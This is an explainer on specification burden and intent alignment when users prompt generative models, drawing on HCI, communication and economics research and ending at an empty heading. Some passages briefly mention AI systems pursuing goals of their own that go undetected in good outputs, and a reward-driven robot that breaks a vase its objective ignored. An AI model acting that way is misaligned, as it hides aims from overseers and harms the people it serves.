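# Specification burden and intent alignment in user interaction with generative models

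## What does it mean to specify what you want from a generative model?

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request, or prompt. The prompt is usually ordinary writing, from a few words to several pages long. The model has little other information, so users have to describe what they want in enough detail to get a usable result. This takes time and thought, and people often write and revise long prompts without getting what they had in mind. Researchers in human-computer interaction, software engineering and AI alignment have all worked on this problem, mostly using different terms.

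Suppose an editor at a furniture company needs a picture for the spring catalogue. She types "A family having breakfast at a wooden table, for a furniture catalogue." The model returns a warm, well-composed close shot of two parents and two children laughing over pancakes, with a white cloth on the table. She can't use it because the cloth hides the table, which is what the company sells.

The editor's *intent* is what she wants. She wants a picture that shows the oak and at least two of the legs, in morning light, with a family that looks like the company's customers. She also needs an empty strip at the top for a headline, though she only notices this when she sees a picture without the strip. Intent includes wishes that the user has not stated or has not yet formed.

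She writes a prompt, and the *specification* is the part of her intent that she makes explicit in it: a family, breakfast, a wooden table, a furniture catalogue. In *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen calls a prompt the user's "first rough attempt to externalize intent". On his account, the rest of the intent includes the trade-offs the user would accept, the setting in which the result will be used, and the failures the user would not forgive.

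The model then interprets the request, here as a cheerful family scene with some furniture in it. The *intent gap* is the difference between that interpretation and what the editor wanted. Finally, the model produces the picture, whose *fidelity* is how close it comes to her intent. *Intent Signal Theory* (2026) describes much the same chain: a prompt carries a "source intent", the model recovers part of it, and fidelity is judged at the end.

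Some writers combine the last two steps. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does, which covers both misreading the request and failing to carry it out. It helps to separate these errors because they have different remedies. A clearer prompt may get rid of the tablecloth, but it will do little for a model that cannot draw convincing oak. However, the editor normally sees only the picture and has to work out from it which error occurred.

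Her request was also *underspecified*, because many different pictures would satisfy it and she would accept only some of them. All scene descriptions are underspecified to some degree. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture has to show. People usually don't mention that the figures wear clothes or where the light comes from. A description of a monkey cutting a cake may not include what it cuts with, and what counts as breakfast depends on the country. They treat ambiguity, where the words have two readings (the man who picks up a "bat"), as a related problem.

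Most omissions do no harm. If the editor would take either juice or coffee, she doesn't need to specify the drinks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, therefore limit their definition to omissions of *essential* requirements that leave several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They also think the problem is worse for developers than for people with a single request. The editor needs only one good picture, but a company that reuses her prompt for four hundred products needs it to work every time.

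Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, a position paper, put the comparison between intent and reading into a formula. It concerns agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, using tools, before they report back. A user *H* gives an instruction *q*, from which the agent *C* forms a specification *z_C*. The specification that the user intended is *z_H*. Then

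$$G(H, C; q) = \mathrm{sim}(z_H, z_C),$$

where the score rises as the two come closer. The paper suggests taking *z_H* from human annotation and computing the similarity from word overlap or from the angle between two vectors that represent the texts. This works better as a definition than as a measurement. Annotation needs somebody who can write the whole intent down, which is exactly what the editor could not do. And "an oak table with a cloth" overlaps almost completely with "an oak table without a cloth".

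The editor adds "no tablecloth" to her prompt and gets a table covered in plates. She then adds "few plates", and the camera moves so close that the legs are out of the frame. Wang and colleagues describe a similar "clarification spiral" in programming, where users reject a result, add further requests and run into new misunderstandings. The *specification burden* is the time, thought and frustration it takes her to make her intent explicit enough to get an acceptable picture.

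### From commands to described outcomes

Before generative models, a designer would have made the catalogue picture in an image editor, one operation at a time. *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023) divides the history of computing into three ways of working. In batch processing, from about 1945, users handed in a complete set of instructions and often collected the result the next morning. From about 1964, they could give one command, see its effect and then choose the next. In the third way, which Nielsen calls "intent-based outcome specification", users describe the result they want and the computer finds the steps.

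Nielsen's example was a magazine cover with a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet. He estimated that making it in the Photoshop of 2021 would have taken hundreds of commands. Bing Image Creator returned four pictures in a few seconds, but he was not happy with the space suits.

People described the outcomes they wanted to computers before generative AI. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) cites the database language SQL and the web page language HTML, in which users describe a result and leave the operations to the machine. Those languages have a fixed vocabulary, whereas a prompt can be about anything.

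Describing an outcome instead of giving commands changes when the user makes decisions. A designer who works by commands gets a tablecloth in the picture only by deciding to add one. Nielsen notes that command users can also start without a complete goal, because they see the effect of each step and adjust. When the user describes an outcome, the model makes hundreds of such choices at once, and the user first sees them in the finished picture. Each of these choices is a *default*. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) notes that defaults are often reasonable but are still the model's choices, and that an unstated default is easy to miss in a single answer.

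*Intent by Discovery*, a later essay by Nielsen, argues that a usable statement of intent must include the outcome, the constraints on an acceptable result, and a "delegation boundary", meaning what the system may do on its own. "Plan my Chicago trip" omits the budget, the meetings that cannot move, and whether the system may buy the tickets. The boundary hardly matters for a single picture, but it would matter a good deal if the editor had asked for the whole catalogue page and the system could send files to the printer.

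### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

The standard account of the gap between a user's goal and a machine dates from the period of commands and icons. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) divides this gap into two gulfs. The user crosses the *gulf of execution* by turning a goal into something the system accepts, and the *gulf of evaluation* by interpreting the system's state from the display and judging whether it meets the goal.

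Their example of the second gulf is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it over time and work out the rate mentally. The meter provides the necessary information in the wrong form, and displaying the rate directly would remove this work.

Hutchins and colleagues ask how much of the gulf of execution the system spans and how much is left to the user. A user who must instruct a very simple machine almost bit by bit carries the entire burden. Their account, now forty years old, describes specification burden without using the term. They judge a language for instructing a machine by whether users can say what they want in it and whether they can say it concisely. Ordinary language does very well on the first criterion, but how concise it is depends on the task. It takes a whole sentence,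 such as "Camera slightly above the table top, so that the surface and two legs show", to describe a view that a designer can set with one drag of the mouse.

Hutchins and colleagues also warn against mistaking practice for a better interface. An expert user of the text editor vi told them that he only had to think "delete that word" and his fingers typed the command. They argue that such practice makes the gulf easier to cross but no narrower, and that the system gets credit for the user's work. The same caution applies to people who have become good at writing prompts. Researchers have since added a "gulf of envisioning" for generative models. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain it as the distance between what users intend to do with a model and the prompts they write.

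### Agreeing on what, how and whether it worked

Terry and colleagues rework the two gulfs for systems that let users describe the outcome they want. They split the interaction into three kinds of alignment between user and AI. Their running example is a programmer who asks a coding assistant for a "TODO app".

*Specification alignment* is agreement on what to produce. The request leaves out the programming language, the platform and the features. Before it starts, the assistant might therefore say that it plans to build an app in JavaScript and HTML in which users can add and delete items. The programmer confirms or corrects this until they are reasonably certain that the assistant has understood. Agreement has to be mutual, because users may also need to learn what the system cannot do.

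*Process alignment* is agreement on how to produce the result. For example, the assistant might say which code libraries and style it will use. The process can matter even when the result looks right. In the catalogue case, a model can invent an oak table or build the scene around a photograph of the table that the company sells. Only the second approach makes the picture usable, because it would be dishonest to advertise an invented table.

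*Evaluation alignment* means helping the user judge the result. Terry and colleagues distinguish verification, which is checking that the app does what the programmer asked, from comprehension, which is the stronger demand that the programmer understand the code. Users can usually check a picture quickly, but not hundreds of lines of code.

Each kind has its own gulf. The specification gulf corresponds most closely to the old gulf of execution, and the validation gulf to the old gulf of evaluation. The process gulf relates to both, since knowing how the system worked helps the user steer it and check what it made. It had no real counterpart in 1985, because a user who gives every command already knows the steps.

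The user doesn't have to settle everything beforehand. Terry and colleagues allow for agreement before, during or after the work, and they recommend that the system act first when a wrong attempt has minor consequences. The editor may well learn more about her own wishes from four trial pictures made in a few seconds than from a page of questions. When actions are expensive, unsafe or irreversible, they want the user to check the system's interpretation before it acts.

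The framework classifies problems and is supported by case studies of existing tools such as Midjourney and Copilot, not by measurements of how often each kind of alignment fails. Its categories do seem sensible. Wang and colleagues arrive at a similar division for coding agents, with task alignment, steerability and verification, and add a fourth category, adaptability, for what an agent carries over from earlier work.

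### Two senses of intent alignment

Terry and colleagues use "alignment" for something that a user and a system reach during a task. In AI safety research, the word more often describes what a system is aiming at. The best-known definition of this kind comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), which calls an AI *A* aligned with an operator *H* if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The underlying worry is that a powerful system's goals could conflict with people's, and the stock example is a system whose goal is to make a great many paperclips.

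An aligned assistant can get things wrong under this definition. Christiano imagines an assistant who believes that *H* likes apples and goes out to buy some, when *H* prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what *H* wants and is mistaken only about what that is. Philosophers would call the definition *de dicto* (the aim is "whatever *H* wants") rather than *de re* (the aim is the particular thing *H* in fact wants). Knowing more about *H* would make the assistant better at its job but no more aligned.

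In the narrower sense, intent alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what the user meant by a single request. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the phrase this way, for the problem of getting background, purpose, audience and constraints across in a prompt. The apples count as a failure in this sense.

The two senses can differ because a model can be fully helpful and still misread the request, as a small programming example from Lahiri shows. A user asks for code that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the code might keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it might drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Both are fair readings of the request. A typical model writes the first version. If the user meant the second, the program is wrong, but the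 mistake is easy to overlook because the code runs without error.

A system with aims of its own could also produce exactly the catalogue picture the editor had in mind, and no one could tell from the picture that it had them. Good results in single interactions are therefore weak evidence of intent alignment in Christiano's sense, and an underspecified request that goes wrong is weak evidence against it.

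Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he rejects the answer that a system wants whatever its training rewarded, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people do not take that as their goal. He finds "what H wants" even harder to define. Wishes that the user has not yet formed are a problem for the narrow sense too, since before the first picture arrived the user had no preference about the headline for the model to satisfy.

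### Names for the burden

The literature has no single name for the work of specifying. Some terms describe an activity that researchers can count. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures "prompting effort" by the number, length and kind of prompts. In that experiment, more explicit specifications were still associated with fewer failures after the analysis controlled for prompting effort, so the amount of prompting and the explicitness of a specification are separate quantities.

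Nielsen calls the difficulty of putting a wish into prose the "articulation barrier". The barrier is higher for some people than for others, and he cites literacy research that classes about half the population of rich countries as low-literacy users. *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026) uses the term "prompt–intent alignment". This was the most common difficulty among students who answered an optional question about problems with prompting, appearing in 40% of their comments, though only 12.8% of respondents wrote any.

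Other terms treat this work as a burden. *Alignment Debt* (2025) builds on the concept of user burden, for which Suh and colleagues developed a questionnaire covering difficulty of use, physical effort, time, mental and emotional strain, privacy, and money. Higher total scores correlated strongly with people giving up on a technology. But the questionnaire predates prompting, and *Alignment Debt* argues that it misses the difficulty of writing prompts and the effort of checking the output.

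The terms cover different things, so a finding about one need not apply to another. For example, an editor who thinks for ten minutes and then writes one good prompt has a lower prompt count than a colleague who quickly writes eight careless ones, even though the colleague may well have put in less effort.

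## Why is it hard to put intent into a prompt?

The editor at the furniture company left many things out of her prompt, for different reasons. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases in a taxonomy applied to systems from 198 research papers. The drinks are "underconstrained" because any reasonable choice will do. The table legs are "underexpressed" because she wanted them in view but did not say so. The headline strip is "indeterminate" because she formed a preference about it only when she had a picture in front of her.

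Advice to write prompts more carefully assumes that the user has the missing detail in mind but left it out of the prompt. Even when that is true, the user may be unable to put the detail into words. Ram and colleagues cite Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People often recognise a good result without being able to state what makes it good. The editor might reject an image of a family as too posed but be unable to describe the faces she would accept.

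### The gulf of envisioning

Donald Norman divided the use of a computer into seven stages, beginning with setting a goal and then forming an intention. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) argue that interface research has mostly taken the second stage for granted. A writer who clicks the "Bold" button has already decided what to do, and the button shows that it can be done. A language model chooses and carries out the steps, which leaves the user to form the intention. This creates the gulf of envisioning, because the user has to anticipate how the model will respond to a prompt in order to write a good one.

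Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants a retirement toast for her friend Taylor and types "Write a toast for Taylor". She could have asked for a heartwarming toast for her best friend's retirement party, about five minutes long, with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. The researchers find three gaps that keep her from writing the longer prompt.

The *capability gap* is the difficulty of turning a goal into a plan that the model can carry out. If the woman wrote the toast herself, she would remember a story, drop it for a better one and notice halfway through that she needed an ending. Many of these decisions come up only as she writes. When the model writes the toast, she has to make them in advance or leave them to the model. Subramonyam and colleagues compare this to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.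 The task is so familiar that people have trouble listing its steps, and they can't look at a half-made sandwich to see what comes next.

The *instruction gap* is the difficulty of finding words that produce the planned result. Suppose the woman now knows that she wants the golf story and a warm ending. She can tell the model to speak as a best friend or as the event's host, and she can ask for "funny" or "heartfelt", but she can't predict what each choice will change. According to Subramonyam and colleagues, small changes in wording can produce very different outputs, even when a person would understand the request the same way. They were writing about 2023 models and did not measure the effect, so it may be weaker in current models.

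The *intentionality gap* appears when the model returns the toast. The woman who typed five words can see the whole toast, and it reads well enough, but she has no plan of her own to judge it against, so she can't tell whether it could be better, or how. The older gulf of evaluation is a different problem. The operator of the water tank knew what rate he wanted, but the meter didn't show the rate.

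*Envisioning* (Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025), a one-page conference abstract, lists the same three difficulties as the 2024 paper but swaps two of the labels. It uses "intentionality gap" for not knowing what the task should be and "capability gap" for not knowing what to expect from the output. It is better to keep the 2024 usage, in which the capability gap concerns planning and the intentionality gap concerns judging, because the 2024 paper explains its terms at length and the abstract does not.

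Typing five words can be a reasonable choice. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that users weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against the likely gain, and a generic toast may be good enough. The woman can also start with the short prompt and correct the result. But each round of reading and rewriting takes time, and she may fixate on the first draft. Research on design has found that people make small improvements to the first solution they see instead of looking for a different one. Subramonyam and colleagues suspect that this affects users with vague intentions most, because they have no clear idea of their own to compare with the first draft.

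They also cite an early study of artists who made still-life drawings. Those who spent time handling and rearranging the objects produced drawings that experts judged more original, and they had more professional success years later. This fits the idea that exploring a problem leads to better work, although better artists may also explore more. The rest of the argument is theoretical. It draws on older psychology and an analysis of existing tools, and does not estimate how often each gap causes a prompt to fail.

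Subramonyam and colleagues mostly describe the gulf as a problem users face when writing a prompt. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found that it returned at every step where users had to correct a spreadsheet agent. This matters more in longer tasks. The study's tool offered help with formulating the task, but this help was designed for users who knew their goals and fell short when they did not.

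### What prompting demands of the user

Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, examine the same difficulty in terms of *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. A reader uses metacognition when she notices that she has not understood a page and goes back to it. Tankelevitch and colleagues compare a user of generative AI to a manager who delegates work to a team. The manager has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks she can explain, judge what comes back and change the plan if necessary.

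First, users have to know their own goal. Someone emailing a senior colleague usually finds the right tone without putting it into words. To get the same email from a model, they have to notice that the tone matters and say what it should be. They may also have to break up the task, for example by asking the model to combine their notes, then cut them to two paragraphs, then adjust the tone.

Suppose the email comes back stiff and too long. He now has to judge his own prompt, which is hard because a poor result has several possible causes. The prompt may have been vague, the model may be bad at this kind of email, or he may have been unlucky, since the same prompt can produce a better email on the next try. Finally, he has to decide whether to reword the prompt, split the task further or run the same prompt again. Any change may spoil a part that was already right.

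Tankelevitch and colleagues support this account with earlier user studies. In one, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) had people without AI expertise improve a chatbot by writing prompts. Participants struggled to get started and drew firm conclusions from very few attempts. Some avoided effective ways of prompting even after the interviewer had shown them that these worked. Tankelevitch and colleagues see this as partly a failure of metacognition, because participants were too sure of their approach and too slow to change it. They concede that the system gave participants no feedback on their prompts, which would make it hard for anyone to learn. They did not measure the participants' metacognition, so this is an interpretation.

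In studies of experienced users, programmers who divided their work into small, well-defined jobs did well with the coding assistant Copilot, and one developer wrote instructions as precisely "as I would for a stupid collaborator". Their main advantage was a habit of working out their requirements, which they had learned before they began prompting models. Libraries of ready-made prompts can supply the wording, but users still have to recognise whether a prompt fits their case.

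Tankelevitch and colleagues also distinguish metacognitive demand from mental effort in general. Dictating a prompt takes less effort than typing it, but it would not help the man with the email work out what tone he wants.

### Wishes that form along the way

Even a very self-aware user can't report a wish they haven't formed yet. *ToMigo* (2026), a study of a graphic design tool, gives some idea of how common such wishes are. Participants wrote a short brief for a design, such as a cartoon-style book cover with a magician. They then searched online for four to six pictures that conveyed their idea, and listed at least four features the design should have. The analysis covered 280 design ideas.

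The briefs stated 49% of the listed features outright and implied another 35%. The remaining 16% contradicted the brief, had nothing to do with it or followed from it only weakly. *ToMigo* treats these as wishes that became important during the design process, but participants listed their features before they saw any generated design. Searching for pictures probably brought out some of the new wishes, and perhaps being asked for a list did too. Users can apparently discover part of their intent before the model has produced anything, if something prompts them to think about what they want.

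Other wishes do depend on the output. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) observed 24 people using Marble, a commercial system that turns a text prompt into a three-dimensional scene users can move around in. Participants could create any world they liked and revise it until they were satisfied or wanted to stop, and they thought aloud as they worked. All had used general AI tools before.

Several participants used their first prompt to see how the system would respond, rather than to specify what they wanted. They started with something short and general and added detail afterwards. As they moved through the finished worlds, they noticed missing elements and problems of scale, and revised what they expected. These first prompts will look underspecified to anyone who reads them as finished requests.

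Pyae also found that some parts of an intent are much easier to put into words than others. Participants readily described themes, moods, objects and activities, as in "Christmas tree and lobby and family gathering", but rarely described layout, scale or relative position. Even when revising a world they were unhappy with, they typically added people, beach chairs or a time of day and left the arrangement of the space to the system. Pyae calls this "asymmetric expressibility" and attributes it to language, which conveys meaning and atmosphere well but has limited means of expressing exact spatial relations, such as the editor's camera angle.

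Pyae's explanation is plausible, but the study can't fully separate the limits of language from those of the model. One participant asked for "only one table and some sofa" with three people sitting on it, and Marble did not reliably produce the numbers requested, although they were clearly stated. A better model might correct this failure of fidelity without any change in how people write. Participants also left out spatial instructions even when the layout was what bothered them, which is stronger evidence for a limit of language. Because participants used only text, the study does not show how much a sketch would have helped.

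The time and credits needed for each attempt also limited how much participants could learn from the results. Marble usually took 8 to 16 minutes to generate a world, and sometimes more than 30. Participants became reluctant to wait that long to test changes that might not help, and one ran out of credits. Another saw no visible difference after a revision, rewrote the prompt from scratch and got what he wanted. Some problems were unrelated to intent, such as several people being unable to find the prompt box. But if people form part of their intent only when they see results, slow and expensive generation will keep them from forming it.

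### How people instruct other people

People often give each other vague instructions and still get what they want. To see how instructing a language model differs from instructing a person, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompts*, had the same people do both. They divided eight people who had used language models before into four pairs, each with a user and an assistant. Two pairs worked on a task with fairly simple criteria, such as choosing gifts for family or friends, and the other two worked on a more open task, such as learning web development.

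Each user did the task once with GPT-4 in the ChatGPT interface and once with the human assistant, and had up to 15 minutes each time. The assistant could also use GPT-4, so the model's knowledge was available in both conditions. The user and assistant talked over a video call with the cameras off and used a shared document for anything hard to say aloud.

The human assistants asked for information that users had not offered, such as their situation, the reasons behind a remark and examples of what they meant. They also asked which suggestion the user liked best and what they could improve. When they consulted GPT-4, they passed on only the suggestions that seemed to fit what the user had told them. GPT-4 on its own mostly answered the prompt as written, often with a long list.

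The users also behaved differently with a human assistant than with GPT-4. They explained to the human why they disliked a suggestion, corrected misunderstandings, interrupted with questions and volunteered more background. When GPT-4 made suggestions they disliked, they tended to skip them and continue with the good ones, which leaves the model with little information about what to fix in the next round.

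These are initial results from four conversations of each kind. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the human assistants' answers came closer to what users wanted, so the study is better evidence of what people do for each other than of how much it helps. Users could speak to the human but had to type to GPT-4, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the interruptions and quick feedback. Each user also did the same task twice, so the second attempt could benefit from the first.

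A much older theory explains why they do it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that conversation depends on *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know that they share. People add to it by "grounding", or establishing that the listener has understood what the speaker meant. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On their account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it.

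Two people in conversation need to understand each other only well enough for the purpose at hand, and both have to believe that they do. They follow what Clark and Brennan call the principle of *least collaborative effort*: each tries to keep down their combined work, not just their own. This is why speakers often start with an imperfect phrase. In another example, an expert explaining how to assemble a pump mentions a small spout, compares it to the tip of an oil can and waits for an "okay" before going on. This can take less work than composing a description that nobody could mistake. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) had earlier described how speaker and listener repair, expand or replace such a phrase until both accept it.

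The human assistants' behaviour fits this account well. They asked questions to check what they had understood, and the users replied with corrections and extra background. Neither side had to produce a full specification, because each could rely on the other to notice what was missing.

Clark and Brennan also explain that the effort of planning a message, producing it, changing speakers and repairing mistakes depends on the medium. Changing speakers takes little effort face to face but much more by letter, so letter writers try to do more in each turn. A prompt resembles a letter in this respect, even if the reply arrives in seconds. The user can revise it before sending but gets no nod or puzzled look while writing it. If the model replies with a finished picture, the user can't see how it interpreted the request until the work is done. The user therefore has to do nearly all the planning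 and foresee misunderstandings that a listener would have caught.

Some of the common ground exists before the conversation starts. Subramonyam and colleagues note that someone who needs a toast for Taylor's retirement might ask a person who knows Taylor and has been to many retirement parties. "Write a retirement toast" would then be enough.

### Do human colleagues do any better?

Human colleagues misread briefs too, so it may be unfair to hold a model to a standard that people don't meet. To help test this objection, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matching task in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. A "director" sees 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and describes them by text chat to a "matcher", who has to pick them out of 16 and put them in the same order. The baskets have no obvious names. The same partners do this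 four times with the same baskets in a new order each time, and they can send as many messages as they like.

Zeng and colleagues assigned each role to either a person or OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They analysed 32 pairs of humans, 22 pairs with a human director and an AI matcher, 17 with an AI director and a human matcher, and 18 in which GPT-5.2 played both roles. Everyone typed, so the people didn't have the advantage that speech gave the human assistants in Kim and colleagues' study.

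| Director and matcher | Accuracy in the first round | Change over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 80% | Rose to over 90% |
| Human and AI | Lowest of the four | No improvement |
| AI and human | 85% | Fell steeply |
| AI and AI | 92% | Fell to 77% |

The objection holds for first attempts, since human pairs got about a fifth of the baskets wrong in the first round and pairs of AI models did better. The difference came in later rounds, when the human pairs became more accurate while using fewer words. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket they had discussed at length in the first two rounds. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts experiments from the 1960s in which people describing unfamiliar patterns over the telephone also needed fewer and fewer words as they went on.

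GPT-5.2 had the full conversation history but made little use of it. As director, it kept writing long descriptions and sometimes added details to ones that had already worked. As matcher, it asked for confirmation whether or not there was any doubt. Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher, the setup closest to ordinary prompting, needed far more words and turns than human pairs. Participants rated human partners between 4.25 and 4.88 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, and AI partners below 3. Some human matchers tried to ask the AI director questions and then gave up.

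Zeng and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, the step-by-step working a model does before it answers, to keep the replies quick. When they switched it on for a few pairs of AI models, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% in every round. They take the lack of steady improvement as a sign that the models still built no common ground, but scores that high leave little room to improve. Message length is better evidence of this, because the models kept writing long descriptions even with reasoning on. The researchers tested reasoning only once or twice at each level and never with a human partner, and more capable models have come out since. The steep decline may therefore not apply to the systems people use now.

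The task also leaves out much of what makes prompting difficult. The director can see the correct order on the screen, so the intent is complete from the start and only the instruction gap remains. A photographer given the editor's original brief might well have put a cloth on the table, and would have known no more than the editor did about the strip for the headline. But one who had worked on last year's catalogue would probably have asked where the headline would go.

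## How much detail is it worth putting into a prompt?

A prompt has to supply only the difference between what the model would produce by default and what the user would accept. Similarly, a photographer who worked on last year's catalogue can manage with a shorter brief than a stranger, because the editor could use more of the pictures they would take anyway. Information theory offers a rough way to measure how much a prompt must supply.

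### Counting what the prompt has to supply

The editor's short prompt could lead to a great many pictures, of which she would accept some fraction *p*. An instruction that rules out half of the remaining pictures supplies one *bit* of information. To leave only acceptable pictures, her further instructions must supply at least

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p} \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose half of the default pictures leave the table bare, a quarter of those show the surface and two legs, one in eight of those has morning light and a suitable family, and one in sixteen of those has an empty strip for the headline. Then *p* is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/16, or 1/1024, and the editor needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 bits. A blogger who wants any cheerful breakfast scene and would accept one picture in four needs only 2 bits, so people with common tastes can say less. The number of bits also depends on the model. If the next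 version stops putting cloths on tables, the editor needs one bit fewer for the same picture.

Ten bits is the information in ten yes-or-no answers, but real prompts need many more words than that suggests, because few phrases divide the possible pictures in half and because the editor doesn't know the model's defaults. She may write a sentence asking for morning light that the model would have supplied anyway.

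She could also write nothing more and keep generating pictures until she sees a good one. On average this takes 1/*p* attempts, which is 4 for the blogger and 1,024 for the editor. Each extra bit of information makes a prompt slightly longer but doubles the average number of attempts, so trying again works well only for easily satisfied users.

The arithmetic is idealised, because it assumes that the model follows every instruction perfectly and that the user can sort all possible pictures into acceptable and unacceptable ones. But it shows why no prompt can be complete. The more exactly the editor wants her picture to match an idea, down to the position of each plate, the smaller *p* becomes and the more she has to write. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) shows that conveying a preference exactly on a continuous scale would take an infinite amount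 of information. A digital picture has a finite number of pixels, so the editor would have a finite amount to write, but still far more than anyone would.

### Prompts as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that designers write for AI systems with contracts between people. Contracts are almost always incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything that might happen, and writing a clause for every possibility would cost more than it is worth. Some things that matter to the parties are also hard to describe in terms a court could check.

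Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. The reward doesn't penalize breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, even though their contract probably wouldn't mention it. People fill such gaps from law, custom and common sense. Courts read implied terms into contracts, and workers know roughly what their employer would object to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way, instead of relying on designers to specify everything.

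They were writing about reward functions, but the argument applies well to prompts. Nobody would ask the editor to specify that the father should have two arms. An important difference is that the parties to a contract can find out which terms the law will apply if they leave something out, whereas a user usually can't look up a model's defaults and has to discover them from the output.

The comparison also suggests that an incomplete prompt is often sensible, because writing another sentence can take more effort than the improvement is worth.

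### When the default is good enough

Castro and colleagues model this trade-off mathematically. They reduce a user's preference to a single number *t*, such as how long an abstract should be or how far to the left or right an article should lean. Preferences across the population follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The AI learns the curve in training, but not where a particular user falls on it.

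The user sends the AI a signal *s*, which equals *t* plus random noise. This stands for the whole interaction, including the prompt, any follow-up messages and manual edits. The user chooses how noisy the signal is, and less noise takes more effort. The AI then applies Bayes' rule to combine the signal with what it knows about the population:

$$\text{output} = (1-w)\,s + w\,\mu.$$

Here *w* is the weight on the default output μ. If the user says nothing, *w* is 1 and the AI returns the default. More informative signals bring *w* closer to 0. For a user at distance *d* from the average, the expected loss is

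$$L = w(1-w)\sigma^2 + w^2d^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The first two terms add up to the expected squared fidelity error. One comes from noise in the signal and the other from the pull towards the default. The last term is the communication burden, which grows without limit as *w* approaches 0. The burden per unit of information, λ, is high for a journalist rushing out breaking news and low for a novelist who cares about every phrase. Users can also do the task themselves, which takes a fixed effort Γ and gives them exactly what they want.

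Castro and colleagues prove that users fall into at most three groups. Users near the average accept the default, those further away share information, and the most unusual users work without AI. The table applies their formulas with their illustrative values (σ = 1, λ = 1, Γ = 1.4).

| Distance from the average | What the user does | Fidelity error | Communication cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
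| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | Accepts the default | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | Shares information | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 2.5 | Shares information | 0.34 | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| 5 | Works without AI | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |

With these values, about 61% of the population say nothing about their preference and about one in 20,000 works alone. If the penalty for working alone falls from 1.4 to 1, about 15% work alone. These shares depend on the chosen values and are not estimates of real behaviour.

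Users at the edge of the default group lose the most fidelity. Someone at 0.5 gets a result close to their taste without trying, while someone at 1.5 would find the default so far off that it is worth correcting. At 0.87 the default is noticeably wrong, but the effort of correcting it would slightly outweigh the error, so the user keeps it. Total loss, which includes effort, keeps rising with distance, so more unusual users are worse off overall even though they get closer to what they want.

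The formulas also imply that a vague prompt can be worse than none. For a user 0.5 standard deviations from the average, the error is 0.25 with no prompt. A vague prompt can raise it to as much as 0.33, because the AI moves away from a default that was already close and toward a noisy signal. The error falls below 0.25 only when the prompt is clear enough that the AI puts less than a third of the weight on the default. A vague prompt can backfire in this way for users within about 0.71 standard deviations of the average, or roughly half the population.

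Making communication easier reduces the share of people who accept the default only modestly, from 61% to about 54% when λ falls from 1 to 0.5. At λ = 0.5, giving just a little detail is never a user's best choice. At the edge of the group that accepts the default, users switch abruptly from saying nothing to sending a signal strong enough to cut the weight on the default to about 0.37.

A real request has many features, and the editor may have ordinary tastes on most of them. Castro and colleagues expect the same forces to act on each feature separately, but they have not worked out that case. If they are right, she should leave the plates and curtains to the model and describe the table legs, where her wishes differ most from the default and a mistake makes the picture useless.

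### Why outputs become more alike

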